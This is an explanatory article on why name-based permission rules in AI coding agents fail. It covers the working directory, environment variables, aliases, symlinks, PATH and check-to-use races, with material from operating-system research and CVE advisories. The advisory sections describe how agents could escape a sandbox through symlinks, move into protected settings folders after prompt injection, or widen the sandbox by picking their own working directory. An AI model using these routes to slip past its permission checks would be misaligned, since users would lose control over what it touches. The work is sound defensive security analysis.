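# How working directory, environment variables, aliases, symlinks and PATH undermine AI agent permissions based on names

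## What does an agent's permission rule check, and what does it leave out?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a program that uses a language model to read and edit source files and run commands such as test suites and build tools, often for many steps without human input. Because these agents often run on a developer's own machine, their makers let users restrict them with permission rules, which are patterns matched against the text of a command or a file path. But what a command does also depends on things outside its text, such as the directory it runs in. Security advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe a series of flaws caused by this mismatch.

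### From the model's proposal to an action

A language model produces text and can't run anything. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model, including the loop, the tools and the safety controls. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a command or open a file, the harness determines what happens to it.

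Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, describes one turn of the loop. The model returns a block containing a command. The application runs the command in a shell, a program such as Bash that interprets command lines and starts other programs. The application then sends the output to the model, which returns either another command or a text reply.

The harness compares each tool call with its permission rules, then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user. If the call goes ahead, a shell or a file tool carries it out under the account of whoever launched the agent. The operating system treats that shell or tool like any other program the user runs, so it can open whatever the user could open, a power known as ambient authority. Unless a sandbox confines the process, the rule is the only automatic barrier between the model's output and the user's files.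 UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* note that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

Anthropic states that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while the prose instructions that developers write for the model affect only what the model attempts. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that about 4–16% of the prose security rules that Yan's method picked up had a built-in control that could enforce them, depending on how close a match Yan required. Even that range may overstate how many rules can be reliably enforced, because Yan counted a rule as matched if the documentation offered a control for it, whether or not the control works every time.

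### How the rules are written

According to *Configure permissions*, Anthropic's manual page for Claude Code's permission rules, Claude Code can by default read files in the project without approval. It needs approval to read files outside the project, edit files, or run shell commands, except for a built-in set of harmless commands such as `ls`. Users adjust these defaults with rules of the form `Tool(specifier)`. The specifier can be a pattern, which Claude Code matches against the command line for Bash rules and against the file path for read and edit rules.

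| Rule | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm run build)` | That exact command line |
| `Bash(git log *)` | Any command line that begins with `git log` |
| `Read(docs/**)` | As an allow rule, everything under `docs` in the current directory |
| `Read(/docs/**)` | Everything under `docs` in a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule |
| `Read(~/notes/**)` | Everything under `notes` in the user's home directory |
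| `Read(//tmp/scratch.txt)` | That one absolute path |

Unix users may misread the fourth row, because a single leading slash normally means the root of the file system. In a Claude Code rule, it means a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule, so the same line covers one place in a project's settings and another in the user's personal settings. Relative patterns also vary with the type of rule. An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the `src` folder directly under the current directory, while a deny rule with the same pattern covers `src` folders at any depth.

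Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so if a deny rule covers every command of some program, an allow rule for one harmless subcommand has no effect. When no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens, and in Manual mode Claude Code usually prompts the user. Claude Code also splits a compound command at its operators and requires permission for every part, so permission for one program doesn't extend to a second one chained after it.

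Cursor's rules are simpler. Its *permissions.json reference* says that each entry in the terminal allow-list is a command or the beginning of one, which Cursor compares with the text of each command. The entry `git` admits `git status` but not `gitk`, a different program. The reference also warns that the allow-list is a convenience and "not a security guarantee". In the mode that Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends, a command that isn't on the list runs in a sandbox if possible. Otherwise, it goes to a classifier, a small language model used to decide whether to allow it.

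OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a boundary that the operating system enforces on the commands Codex runs. By default, commands have no network access and can write only inside the workspace, which consists of the current directory and temporary directories. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. The boundary also applies to any program that a command starts, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains, whereas a rule over command text can't restrict those programs.

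But Codex also has rules based on names. OpenAI's *Rules* describes patterns that match the first few words of a command. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. A rule's default decision is "allow", which in Codex means running the command outside the sandbox. Commands on Cursor's list also skip its sandbox restrictions. In both products, a string match can therefore switch off the sandbox, which is the stronger control, so it matters whether the string reliably indicates what the command will do.

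### Five things outside the string

A Unix shell needs more than the text of a command line to interpret it. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) defines the standard shell mathematically, using a state with nearly twenty components, including variables, functions, aliases and the working directory. The file system adds more. Five parts of this ambient execution state matter most for permission rules: the working directory, environment variables, aliases, symlinks and PATH.

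The working directory is the folder in which a process is currently running. The system resolves every relative path from there, so `docs/intro.md` refers to a different file in each project. Some programs also read configuration from it. Anthropic's Claude Code prompts the user for approval when a command changes to a different directory and then runs the version-control program git, because git can execute scripts it finds there.

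Environment variables are named pieces of text that a process inherits from whatever started it. Programs read settings from them, such as the language of their messages or the location of a configuration file, and these inherited settings don't appear in the command line.

An alias is a word the shell replaces with other text before it runs the line. People define aliases in their shell's start-up file to save typing or to add an option they always want. Anthropic documents that Claude Code loads this file and applies the user's aliases to the agent's commands, but its Bash rules match the text the model wrote.

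A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file system entry that redirects one path to another. A program that opens the link normally gets the target, with no sign of the redirection. Directories can also be links, so any component of a path may lead somewhere unexpected.

PATH is the environment variable that lists, in order, the directories in which the shell looks for programs. When a command begins with a bare name, the shell runs the first program of that name that it finds. If a machine has two versions of a tool with the same name, the order of the list determines which one runs. Most other variables affect how a program behaves rather than which program runs.

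### The gap between a rule and an effect

Let s be the string that the harness checks, either a command line or a path. A rule is a predicate R(s), true when the rule accepts the string. Let σ be the ambient execution state when the command runs, and let E(s, σ) be the effect: everything that happens as a result, including what other programs do when the command starts them in turn. Finally, let P be the set of effects that the rule's author is willing to permit, and Σ the set of states that can arise while the agent works. The rule is sound if

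for every σ in Σ and every s: R(s) implies E(s, σ) ∈ P.

The "for every σ" condition is hard to satisfy because someone who writes a rule normally has only one state in mind, the state σ₀ of their own terminal, and checks that the accepted commands do sensible things there. A rule can pass every test in σ₀ and still be unsound, because those tests don't cover the other states in Σ.

Under this condition, a narrower pattern may not help. A sound rule accepts only strings whose effects are permitted in every state, so adding a state to Σ can shrink the set of acceptable strings but never enlarge it. If a program's name resolves in even one reachable state to a program the rule's author would not have approved, an exact-match rule for a single command line beginning with that name is as unsound as a rule with a wildcard.

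Deny rules have a separate weakness, which is that the same effect can usually be written in many ways. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For instance, a rule against `git push` misses a push with an option between the two words. A better parser could in principle catch more of these variants because the information is in the string s, but no parser can recover σ from s alone.

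R(s) is an idealisation because real harnesses sometimes check more than s. A relative path pattern, for example, depends on the current directory. For symlinks, Claude Code's own file tools apply an allow rule only if both the requested path and the file it resolves to match. Such checks have the form R(s, σ′), where σ′ is the part of the state that the harness inspects. Whether they are sound depends on what σ′ omits and on whether anything changes between the check and the use.

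### A docs folder and a formatter

For example, a technical writer might keep pages in the `docs` folder of a project called `guide` and format them with `docfmt`, an invented program that prints a neatly wrapped copy of a page. Two rules seem enough for the agent: it may read anything under `docs`, and it may run `docfmt` on pages under `docs`. The writer expects the agent to use the current edition of the pages and the installed version 2 of `docfmt`, with lines wrapped at 80 characters and the output printed to the screen, leaving the page unchanged. The example involves no attacker and no file that anyone would want to hide.

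| Part of the state | Accepted string | Effect in the writer's usual state | Effect in another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory | `docfmt docs/intro.md` | In `guide`, prints the current introduction | In `guide/first-edition`, which has its own `docs` folder, prints the old introduction |
| Environment variable | `docfmt docs/intro.md` | With no width set, wraps lines at 80 characters | With a width of 120 set, wraps lines at 120 |
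| Alias | `docfmt docs/intro.md` | With no alias, prints the copy and leaves the page alone | With an alias that adds a "save" option, overwrites the page |
| Symbolic link | `docs/intro.md` (a read) | The path is an ordinary file, so the read returns the published page | The path is a link into `drafts`, so the read returns an unfinished page from outside `docs` |
| PATH | `docfmt docs/intro.md` | The shell finds version 2 first | The shell finds version 1 first, which numbers the headings differently |

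A rule that checks only the string gives the same result in both states, in every row. A line width of 120 isn't a breach, but the other differences are more serious: the alias turns a read-only operation into a write, and the link takes a read outside the one folder the rule was about. Replacing the wildcard in the second rule with the exact command `docfmt docs/intro.md` wouldn't change any of the formatter's rows.

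Claude Code would handle the link better than the table suggests if its own Read tool opened the page, because the target lies outside `docs` and the allow rule for `docs` would not apply. That protection is lost if `docfmt` opens the page instead. Anthropic says that deny rules on paths cover Claude Code's file tools and certain shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not arbitrary programs that open files themselves. The UT Austin slides make the general point that such rules "govern tool calls, not the processes they start".

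### Why this matters more for an agent than for a person typing

The writer could run `docfmt` by hand for years without trouble. People who type their own commands mostly know which folder they are in, set up their own aliases, and stop when the output looks odd. An agent issues far more commands, and much of a harness's design is meant to let them run without interruption. OpenAI says one reason for its sandbox is to reduce approval fatigue (the tendency to click through prompts after seeing too many). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 permission systems and proposals and compares five commercial agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises its findings by saying that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions by a language model.

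A saved approval applies one decision to many states. When a user of Claude Code approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness stores a rule that, according to Anthropic, applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, including those started in a subdirectory. The user judged the command in σ₀, but the harness will still apply that judgement next month in another folder, with whatever variables and aliases are then set.

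The prompt also gives the user little information. Anthropic's example shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command `npm test`, but not the working directory or the program file that `npm` will resolve to. Even a careful reader is therefore evaluating something close to R(s) and has to supply σ from memory.

State also carries over from one call to the next, and how much depends on the harness. The design in Anthropic's guide to the Bash tool keeps one shell process alive, so a change of directory or a new variable still applies to the next command. Claude Code starts a separate process for each command. According to Anthropic, variables set in one command are gone by the next, and a change of directory survives only if the command succeeds and ends inside the project or another approved directory. Symlinks persist even with separate processes because they are stored on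 disk. A harness that checks each command string separately can therefore accept two commands that are both harmless in σ₀, even though the first changes the state in which the second will run.

The last difference is that strangers can write part of the model's input. An agent reads repository files, web pages and program output, and a language model has no dependable way to tell information from instructions. An attacker can plant text in any of these sources to steer the agent's next tool call, which is called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI warns that this can lead Codex to fetch and follow untrusted instructions. An outsider may therefore influence the choice of s.

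The outsider may also have some influence over σ. A repository from the internet brings its own directories and can bring symlinks, and in Claude Code a project's settings can also supply environment variables. Anthropic partly accounts for this by having Claude Code ignore the allow rules in a project's settings until the user has declared the folder trusted. The definition of soundness has to cover every state in Σ, however unlikely, because someone who can help choose both the command and the state will look for states where the rule gives the wrong result. If accidents were the only concern, a rule that gives the right result in nearly every state might be good enough, since the other states would seldom come up.

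## What did operating-system research already know about checking names?

Checking a name without checking the state that determines what it refers to was a known problem several decades before coding agents. Computer scientists first encountered it as a question about how names work, and later as a class of security flaw that several attempted fixes failed to eliminate.

### A name needs a context

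Saltzer's general account of names in computer systems, *Naming and Binding of Objects* (1978), defines a context as a partial mapping from names to objects. Binding a name adds its mapping to a context, and resolving a name means looking it up in one. A name refers to an object only within a context, and the same name can refer to different objects in different contexts.

Programs rarely specify the context for a name, so the system supplies one, which may be the wrong one. Saltzer describes a user who asks an editor to change a memo named "draft". The editor's programmer may have used the same name for the editor's temporary copy. The file system receives identical text for both names, although the user and the programmer intended different contexts. Saltzer's remedy is a closure, which links the object containing a name to the context that the object's author intended.

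In these terms, a permission rule is a name without its closure. The technical writer meant one edition and one version of `docfmt`, but the harness stores only the rule's text.

Most of the ambient execution state appears in the 1978 paper under other names. Saltzer's "working catalog" is the working directory, and an "indirect entry", which redirects a name to another path, is a symlink. "Search rules", which list the catalogs to look in, correspond to PATH. Saltzer warns that search rules often produce unintended bindings, because the search covers every name in the listed catalogs, including names the user never thought about. Inherited environment variables resemble variables in the programming language APL, where a function's behaviour can depend on data that its caller, or its caller's caller, created. Saltzer doesn't discuss shell aliases, but a table of aliases is also a context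 in Saltzer's sense.

Bindings can also change between when someone chooses a name and when a program uses it. Saltzer calls these unstable bindings and notes that they can make it impossible to be sure of getting the intended object. He explains that systems with such defects still served large communities because users adopted conventions that avoided trouble, and because a system could often resolve an ambiguity by asking the person at the terminal. An agent that runs for hours without prompts can't resolve ambiguities this way.

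The paper also describes an early form of protection by name. Some systems resolved every name in the user's own catalog, so users had no way to name each other's files and couldn't reach them. Once users could choose their working catalog, they could name everything in the file system. Designers then had to restrict the choice of catalog or protect files by a separate mechanism, such as a list of permitted users attached to each file. Path rules for agents bring back protection by name, but, as with `docfmt`, they don't apply to the programs an agent starts.

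Saltzer wrote mainly about sharing and reliability. Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger (2012), in *A rose by any other name or an insane root?*, described how an adversary can trick a program into using an unintended resource by changing the binding between the name and the resource. Whoever controls the context controls which resource the name refers to, even if someone else chose the name and a third person approved it.

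### The check-to-use gap

A harness can try to take the context into account by resolving a path before it applies a rule. Suppose the agent asks to read `docs/intro.md`:

1. The harness resolves the path and finds an ordinary file inside `docs`.
2. The rule permits that file, so the harness approves the request.
3. Another process replaces the file with a link into `drafts`.
4. The file tool asks the operating system to open `docs/intro.md`. The system resolves the path again and opens the unfinished page.

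The system resolved the path twice, and the harness checked only the first result. Let res(s, σ) be the object that the path s refers to in state σ. If σ₁ is the state at the check and σ₂ the state at the use, the harness tests res(s, σ₁) and the file tool opens res(s, σ₂), which may be a different object.

Converting a path to its canonical form before checking it doesn't guarantee that the system will open the file that was checked. A canonical path is still a name, so the system must resolve it again when it opens the file, and by then any directory along the path may have been replaced with a symlink.

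Unix had a built-in example of this gap from 1979. Some Unix programs are "setuid", meaning they run with the privileges of the program's owner instead of those of the person who starts them. A print program might be able to read every file on the machine, even if its user may read only some. The `access` system call let such a program check whether the user had permission to read a given path. The program would then open the path with a second call, and an attacker could change what the path referred to between the two calls.

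Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no sequence of such calls is safe under three assumptions:

- The program can find out about the user's permission only through the path.
- No single call both checks permission and returns the open file, or some other identifier that can't change.
- The attacker can win every race, meaning that the attacker can always make a change between two chosen calls.

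The proof treats the program as a string of calls, writing *a* for each permission check and *o* for everything else, including opening the file. The attacker puts a permitted file at the path just before each *a* and a forbidden file there just after it. Every check then runs on the permitted file, while every other call reaches the same forbidden file. The program finds no inconsistency, however often it compares its results. Dean and Hu note that the argument extends to whenever a program can't check a thing and acquire it in one atomic (uninterruptible) step.

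They then proposed a defence that drops the third assumption. After the usual check and open, the program repeats both calls *k* more times and confirms each time that it has opened the same file. The attacker has to swap files between every two consecutive calls out of 2*k* + 2, which means winning at least 2*k* + 1 races. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability about *p*^(2*k*+1).

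Their measurements suggested that extra rounds help. With no extra rounds, their attack program succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts on a single-processor Linux machine, but 117,573 times in a million on a two-processor Solaris machine. In another Linux test, where they made the races easy to win, successes per 100,000 attempts fell from 99,992 with no extra rounds to 43,479 with one and 550 with five. They recommended seven rounds, which would require an attacker to win 15 races in a row. If the probability of winning each race is *p* = 0.1, the probability of winning all 15 is 10⁻¹⁵.

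A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, defeated the seven-round version of the defence in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. Their attack also worked against more than 100 rounds, and they broke a randomised variant. Dean and Hu had estimated *p* with their own attack program, but a better attacker could bring it close to 1. Borisov and colleagues concluded that privileged programs must never use `access`.

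The theorem still holds, and the 2005 result made its third assumption look realistic. A harness that checks a path more often is therefore repeating a fix that has already failed. The gap between check and use may also be much longer in a harness. Dean and Hu's test program executed 15 of its own instructions between the check and the open, whereas a harness that resolves a path and then asks for approval leaves a gap as long as the user takes to answer. It is better to remove the second assumption by using a single operation that both checks and acquires the file.

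### Judging another program's requests from outside

The closest precedent for an agent's harness is Janus, a tool for confining programs that their users didn't fully trust. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several rounds of building it. A program under Janus ran normally until it made a sensitive system call (a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system). A small kernel module then paused the program and passed the details of the call to a monitor, which was an ordinary process. The monitor checked them against a policy file and allowed or denied the call. If the call was allowed, the kernel then carried it out.

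Like Janus, a harness approves requests that something else will carry out. But Janus checked individual system calls, each with one fairly exact meaning, while a harness checks a line of shell text that may lead to thousands of those calls.

**Copying the system's state.** Janus had to determine whether a network socket used TCP or UDP, because a policy might permit only one of them. It recorded the protocol when a program created a socket and checked that record later. The developers overlooked a system call that lets a program reassign the number it uses for a socket, so the record could list a UDP socket as TCP. Experienced Unix programmers wrote the code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake for several years, until a rewrite. The developers fixed it by having Janus query the kernel instead of keeping its own record.

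A harness makes the same kind of copy if it works out the agent's current directory from the directory changes in earlier commands. The copy stays correct only if the harness detects every way a command can change directory.

Janus also had to turn relative paths into canonical ones. Its first version reimplemented the system's logic for this in the monitor and got it wrong, because the answer depends on details such as which directory the program treats as the root of the file system. Linux has a path whose contents describe whichever process is reading it, so the monitor and the program could look at the same path and find different things. The developers switched to calling the kernel's own function on behalf of the monitored program, which also removed several hundred lines from the monitor.

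Rules that match command strings need a far larger copy, because the harness needs its own parser for the shell language to split a compound command at its operators, as Claude Code does. If that parser parses a command differently from the real shell, the shell runs a different command from the one the harness approved.

Janus guarded the calls that open, rename and delete files, but programs could reach the file system in other ways. A program that crashes can leave a dump of its memory on disk, and one process can pass an open file to another. A background service may look up restricted information for any program that requests it. Two confined programs can also combine their permissions. If one can read private data and the other can use the network, together they can send the data off the machine without either one violating its own policy.

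Indirect routes are normal in an agent harness, because most effects of a test suite or build tool come from other programs that the permitted command starts.

Garfinkel lists several races between the check and the use of a path. A link can change after the check, or someone can move the directory from which the system resolves a relative path. Two threads of one program (streams of execution that share its memory) can share a working directory, so one can change it just after Janus has approved a relative path for the other. A thread could also rewrite the path in memory after the check. Janus prevented this by copying the path into the kernel, but it didn't support multithreaded programs at all.

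A harness has one advantage because it can keep its own copy of the command string where the agent's programs can't alter it. The races over links and directories remain because commands that run in parallel or in the background share one file system.

Garfinkel also examines several attempts to stop link races by forbidding more operations. If the monitor forbids creating links to restricted files, existing links still do harm. If it forbids creating or renaming any link, a program can rename the directory that contains one. Refusing to open a link protects only the last part of a path, because earlier parts may also be links. Garfinkel judged that forbidding operations couldn't solve the problem in general. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to repair a deny-list by adding entries, since each rule was a sensible response to the previous failure.

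Refusing an operation can also cause problems. Some server programs start with full privileges and then give them up, and Garfinkel found several that never checked whether they had succeeded in doing so. If a monitor denied the change, the program kept running with full privileges. An agent's session can go wrong in a similar way if the harness refuses a change of directory and a later command depends on it, because the relative paths in that command then refer to the wrong folder.

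Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* later demonstrated attacks on three other tools of this type and noted that commercial antivirus software widely used system call wrappers. MIT still teaches Garfinkel's paper in an operating-systems course, whose lecture notes, *System call interposition* (2025), present it as an account of why an attractive approach turned out to be so hard.

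### Opening the file instead of approving its name

In *Ostia*, published a year after *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) proposed a "delegating" design, in which the monitor carries out the program's request itself. They call Janus a filtering design because its monitor only allows or denies the request, and the kernel then acts on the original if it is allowed.

A small kernel module blocks every call that would let the confined program obtain a file or network connection directly. A library inside the program turns each blocked call into a message to the monitor. If the policy permits the request, the monitor opens the file and passes back a file descriptor, the number a Unix process uses to refer to an open file. The program then reads and writes through the descriptor without further checks. Changing the path afterwards has no effect, because the descriptor refers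 to the file and the program never resolves the path.

Delegation alone doesn't remove every race, because a monitor that carelessly checks a path and then opens it still leaves a gap between the two steps. But the monitor is a single program, and its developers can write it to follow known safe practice. Garfinkel's 2003 paper describes one such practice, in which the monitor follows the path one component at a time from a working directory that no other process can change, and inspects each link before going on. A filtering monitor would have to rely on every confined program to be that careful.

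The design also deals with much of the copied state. A program under Ostia sends its directory changes to the monitor, so the monitor holds the authoritative working directory and doesn't have to infer it. Starting a new program needed special treatment because a process can't delegate that step to another process. The developers added a kernel call that starts a program from an already open file, which avoids resolving its name a second time.

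Ostia would handle most of the `docfmt` examples sensibly, because it acts after the shell has expanded aliases and searched PATH. It would receive a request to open the page for writing if an alias added a "save" option, and a request for a file outside `docs` if a link led into `drafts`. Ostia doesn't inspect environment variables, so it would allow a line width of 120, but it would check any file that a variable caused the program to open.

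Ostia needed about 200 lines of kernel code, against 1,400 for the version of Janus current at the time, and unlike that version it could run multithreaded programs. Opening a file took about 31 microseconds under Ostia, 20 under Janus and 4 with no sandbox. Ostia slowed a web server, a decompression tool and an audio encoder by at most 0.5% overall, but compiling a small program took 24.5% longer, against 8.1% under Janus. Garfinkel and colleagues thought this tolerable because people seldom need to build software inside a sandbox. Coding agents build software all day, so the worst case in 2004 is their ordinary workload, although timings from a laptop of that period are a poor guide to the slowdown on current machines.

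### Searching for the flaws

Most software still resolves its own names, and *STING* (Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger, 2012) presents a tool for finding programs that do so unsafely. The paper describes a name resolution vulnerability as one in which an adversary changes the bindings in the system's namespace to redirect a program to a resource the adversary chooses. Programmers find these flaws hard to eliminate because the cause lies outside the program. A defence also requires knowing both how the system's names are currently bound and which resource the program was meant to use, and this information is rarely available in one place.

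STING relies on the observation that such an attack is possible whenever the adversary can write to a directory that the program uses to resolve a name. It runs the program and watches each name resolution to find those directories. It then changes the bindings there, as an attacker would, and tests whether the attack succeeds. This test matters because only watching for suspicious sequences of calls produces many false alarms about programs that already have adequate checks, according to UC Riverside's course slides on the subject.

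The tool found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Linux programs on Ubuntu and Fedora. This kind of testing can miss flaws because it covers only the parts of a program that happen to run. *Static Detection of Filesystem Vulnerabilities* (2024) points out this limitation for runtime methods in general. Vulnerabilities of this kind persist. CIRCL's catalogue page *Improper Link Resolution Before File Access ('Link Following')*, which covers only flaws involving links, lists 2,285 vulnerabilities.

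STING's condition closely fits a coding agent working in a downloaded repository, because the harness resolves names through directories and links that an adversary may have set up.

### Check the object, at the moment of use

These works lead to the principle that a system should check the object it will use, at the moment of use. In the earlier notation, the system should compute *o* = res(s, σ) once, apply the rule to *o*, and act on *o* without resolving the name s again. Dean and Hu's theorem explains why a design that resolves the name again can't be safe against a capable attacker, and Ostia showed that resolving it only once was practical for ordinary programs.

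A harness can apply the principle to its own file tools by opening the file, checking what it has opened and reading from that same open file. It can't do the same for a shell command, however closely it examines the string, because it decides before the shell has found the program to run and before that program has opened anything. Most of the objects that matter aren't yet available to check. The check has to happen where the names are resolved, in the operating system or in a monitor like Ostia's that opens resources on the program's behalf.

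## How have the working directory and symbolic links defeated path rules?

Makers of coding agents have repeated several of Janus's mistakes with paths, and in August 2025 they began publishing security advisories about the resulting flaws. An advisory is a short notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and usually the fix. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities.

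### Where the workspace begins

A harness that confines an agent to its workspace must determine where the workspace is and whether a given path lies inside it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that Claude Code versions before 0.2.111 got the second part wrong by comparing the beginning of a path with the working directory as text. If the technical writer had a folder called `guide-archive` next to `guide`, the check would count it as part of the project because its path begins with the same characters. Comparing canonical paths would have avoided this. The two strings were enough to tell these folders apart, whereas the later flaws depended on state outside the string.

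Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, relies on the operating system to enforce its sandbox's limit on writes, but Codex has to specify which folder the limit applies to. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, a flaw in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 let Codex take this folder from the working directory that the model had chosen for a command.

Suppose the writer starts Codex in `guide` and the model asks to run a command in the writer's home directory. The sandbox should block writes there because it is outside the workspace. In the affected versions, Codex could treat the home directory as the workspace. The operating system would then enforce the boundary correctly, but around the wrong folder. Commands could write wherever the Codex process had permission to, although the separate block on network access still worked.

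In the earlier notation, Codex checked part of the state, σ′, but the model supplied the value. Checking more state doesn't help if the harness gets it from the model it is trying to restrict. Even without an attack, a model could have widened its own limits by choosing a parent folder by mistake.

OpenAI fixed this in Codex version 0.39.0 by basing the sandbox boundary on the folder where the user started the session. Codex now canonicalizes and validates that path, and the directory the model chooses no longer determines where the sandbox lets the model write. Codex's editor extension got the same fix in version 0.4.12.

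Claude Code had nearly the opposite flaw, giving the working directory too little weight. It is meant to ask the user before writing to certain folders. One of these, `.claude`, is especially sensitive because it holds Claude Code's own settings, which can include permission rules. NVD's *CVE-2026-25722 Detail* (2026) explains that versions before 2.0.57 didn't properly validate a change of directory combined with a write to a protected folder. An agent that first moved into the folder could create or modify files there without the user's confirmation. Exploiting the flaw reliably required untrusted content in the model's context, as in indirect prompt injection.

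The flaw resembles the `docfmt` example, in which one relative path referred to two editions of a page. Once a shell is inside a folder, a relative path to a file there no longer includes the folder's name, so a check that looks for that name in the path of a write will miss the write. To catch it, the harness has to work out which directory the shell is in after the earlier part of the command.

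As with Janus's copies of system state, this is hard to get completely right. In May 2026, Anthropic fixed another gap of this kind in Claude Code 2.1.149. Some built-in functions of PowerShell, a shell common on Windows, changed the working directory without Claude Code detecting it, so a later command could read outside the workspace.

### Links that lead out of the workspace

Most of the symlink flaws in coding agents are classed as CWE-61, "UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following". A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE number identifies a particular flaw in a product. *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996*, an advisory about Claude Code, defines CWE-61 as opening a file or directory without properly accounting for the possibility that it is a link to somewhere outside the area the software is supposed to control.

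Codex had a flaw of this kind too, recorded as *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. Before version 0.12.0, in the mode that lets it write inside the workspace, Codex followed symlinks out of the working directory because it treated any path that began in the workspace as also ending there. Using this mode in a malicious repository could overwrite files elsewhere and potentially let an attacker run code on the machine.

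Version 0.12.0 fixed the symlink flaw, but the working-directory flaw remained until 0.38.0. Both flaws let an agent write outside the workspace. The first fix didn't solve both because the symlink flaw let a path cross a correctly placed boundary, while the working-directory flaw moved the boundary itself.

Links also defeat deny rules. Suppose the technical writer forbids Claude Code to read anything in `drafts`, and `docs/intro.md` is a link to a page there. The request contains the link's path and the rule contains the target's, so the two don't match. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes this flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.7, which didn't strictly enforce deny rules when it reached a file through a symlink and so could read a file that the user had explicitly denied it access to.

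When a requested path is a symbolic link, an allow rule should apply only if both the path and its target match, but a deny rule must apply if either does. A harness that checks only the requested path can allow access to a target outside the permitted area or miss a deny rule that covers the target.

Anthropic had fixed nearly the same flaw before. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), published four months earlier, versions before 1.0.120 failed to account for symlinks when checking deny rules. GitLab lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected by the later flaw, so either the first fix missed some cases or a later change undid part of it.

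### A sandboxed command and an unsandboxed application

In a sandbox, the operating system can apply its limits to the file a path actually leads to, even when the path goes through a symbolic link. But when a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it confines only shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic. The built-in file tools, such as Read, Edit and Write, run outside it and follow permission rules instead.

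Before version 2.1.64 of Claude Code, a sandboxed process could create a symlink in the workspace that pointed outside it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*. The link didn't let that process write to its target. But when Claude Code's own unsandboxed process later wrote to a path that ran through the link, it followed the link and wrote outside the workspace without asking the user.

In Claude Code, neither the sandboxed command nor the application could have written outside the workspace on its own, but the symbolic link on disk connected the two. Garfinkel had described the same danger of combined permissions in Janus. The application acted much like a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on a resource someone else picked.

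Testing each part separately would probably not have revealed the flaw. The sandbox kept the command's own writes inside the workspace, and the application's path check would have been adequate if its assumption that no other process could plant a link had been true.

At least two more sandbox flaws followed. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes one involving git worktrees, which are additional working copies of a repository. From version 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163, Claude Code let an agent create a worktree with the name git reserves for its own data, and move to worktrees outside the sandbox's context. Combined with symlinks, this could let code run outside the sandbox.

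The other is CVE-2026-88968, which became public in November 2026. According to a post that month by rulestack on the developer site DEV Community, it affected Claude Code versions below 2.1.251 on macOS and let sandboxed code cause one of Claude Code's own edits to land outside the workspace. As in CVE-2026-39861, commands were confined but file tools were not. Anthropic's fix for that earlier flaw, in 2.1.64, seems to have closed one route between the two while keeping the division that made such routes possible.

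### GhostApproval and the meaning of a user's approval

In these cases, a program made the faulty check, but GhostApproval, which the security company Wiz disclosed in July 2026, concerns checks made by people. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the affected products as Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf.

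In this flaw, a repository contains a symlink with a harmless name, such as that of a project settings file. When the user asks the agent to set up the project, the agent proposes an edit to that file. If the user agrees, the agent writes to the link's target, which may be a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. In several of the products, the agent had already resolved the link to the sensitive location, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless name. The user could therefore check only s, as a name-based rule does, even though the information about σ was available.

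Wiz's *GhostApproval* lists how the six vendors responded. Amazon, Google and Cursor promptly shipped fixes in version 1.69.0 of Amazon's language server (a component that works with the editor), version 1.19.6 of Google's product and Cursor 3.0. Amazon's flaw is CVE-2026-12958 and Cursor's is CVE-2026-50549. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report, then stopped responding. Forkast reported that both remained unpatched five months after Wiz first contacted the vendors in February.

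Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our threat model". It argued that users are responsible for the outcome because they must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts a session there, and they then approve the edit as well. Wiz thought that an approval means little if the prompt hides what the user is approving. It advised vendors to resolve symlinks before asking for approval and to flag any write outside the project. But Wiz also treated it as an open design question whether a coding tool should protect its users from a deceptive workspace or leave that to their judgement.

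Anthropic has a point about the first decision. An accurate prompt wouldn't make a hostile repository safe, because someone who trusts a repository will often let the agent run the project's build and test scripts. Unless a sandbox confines them, those scripts can change the user's files without a symlink.

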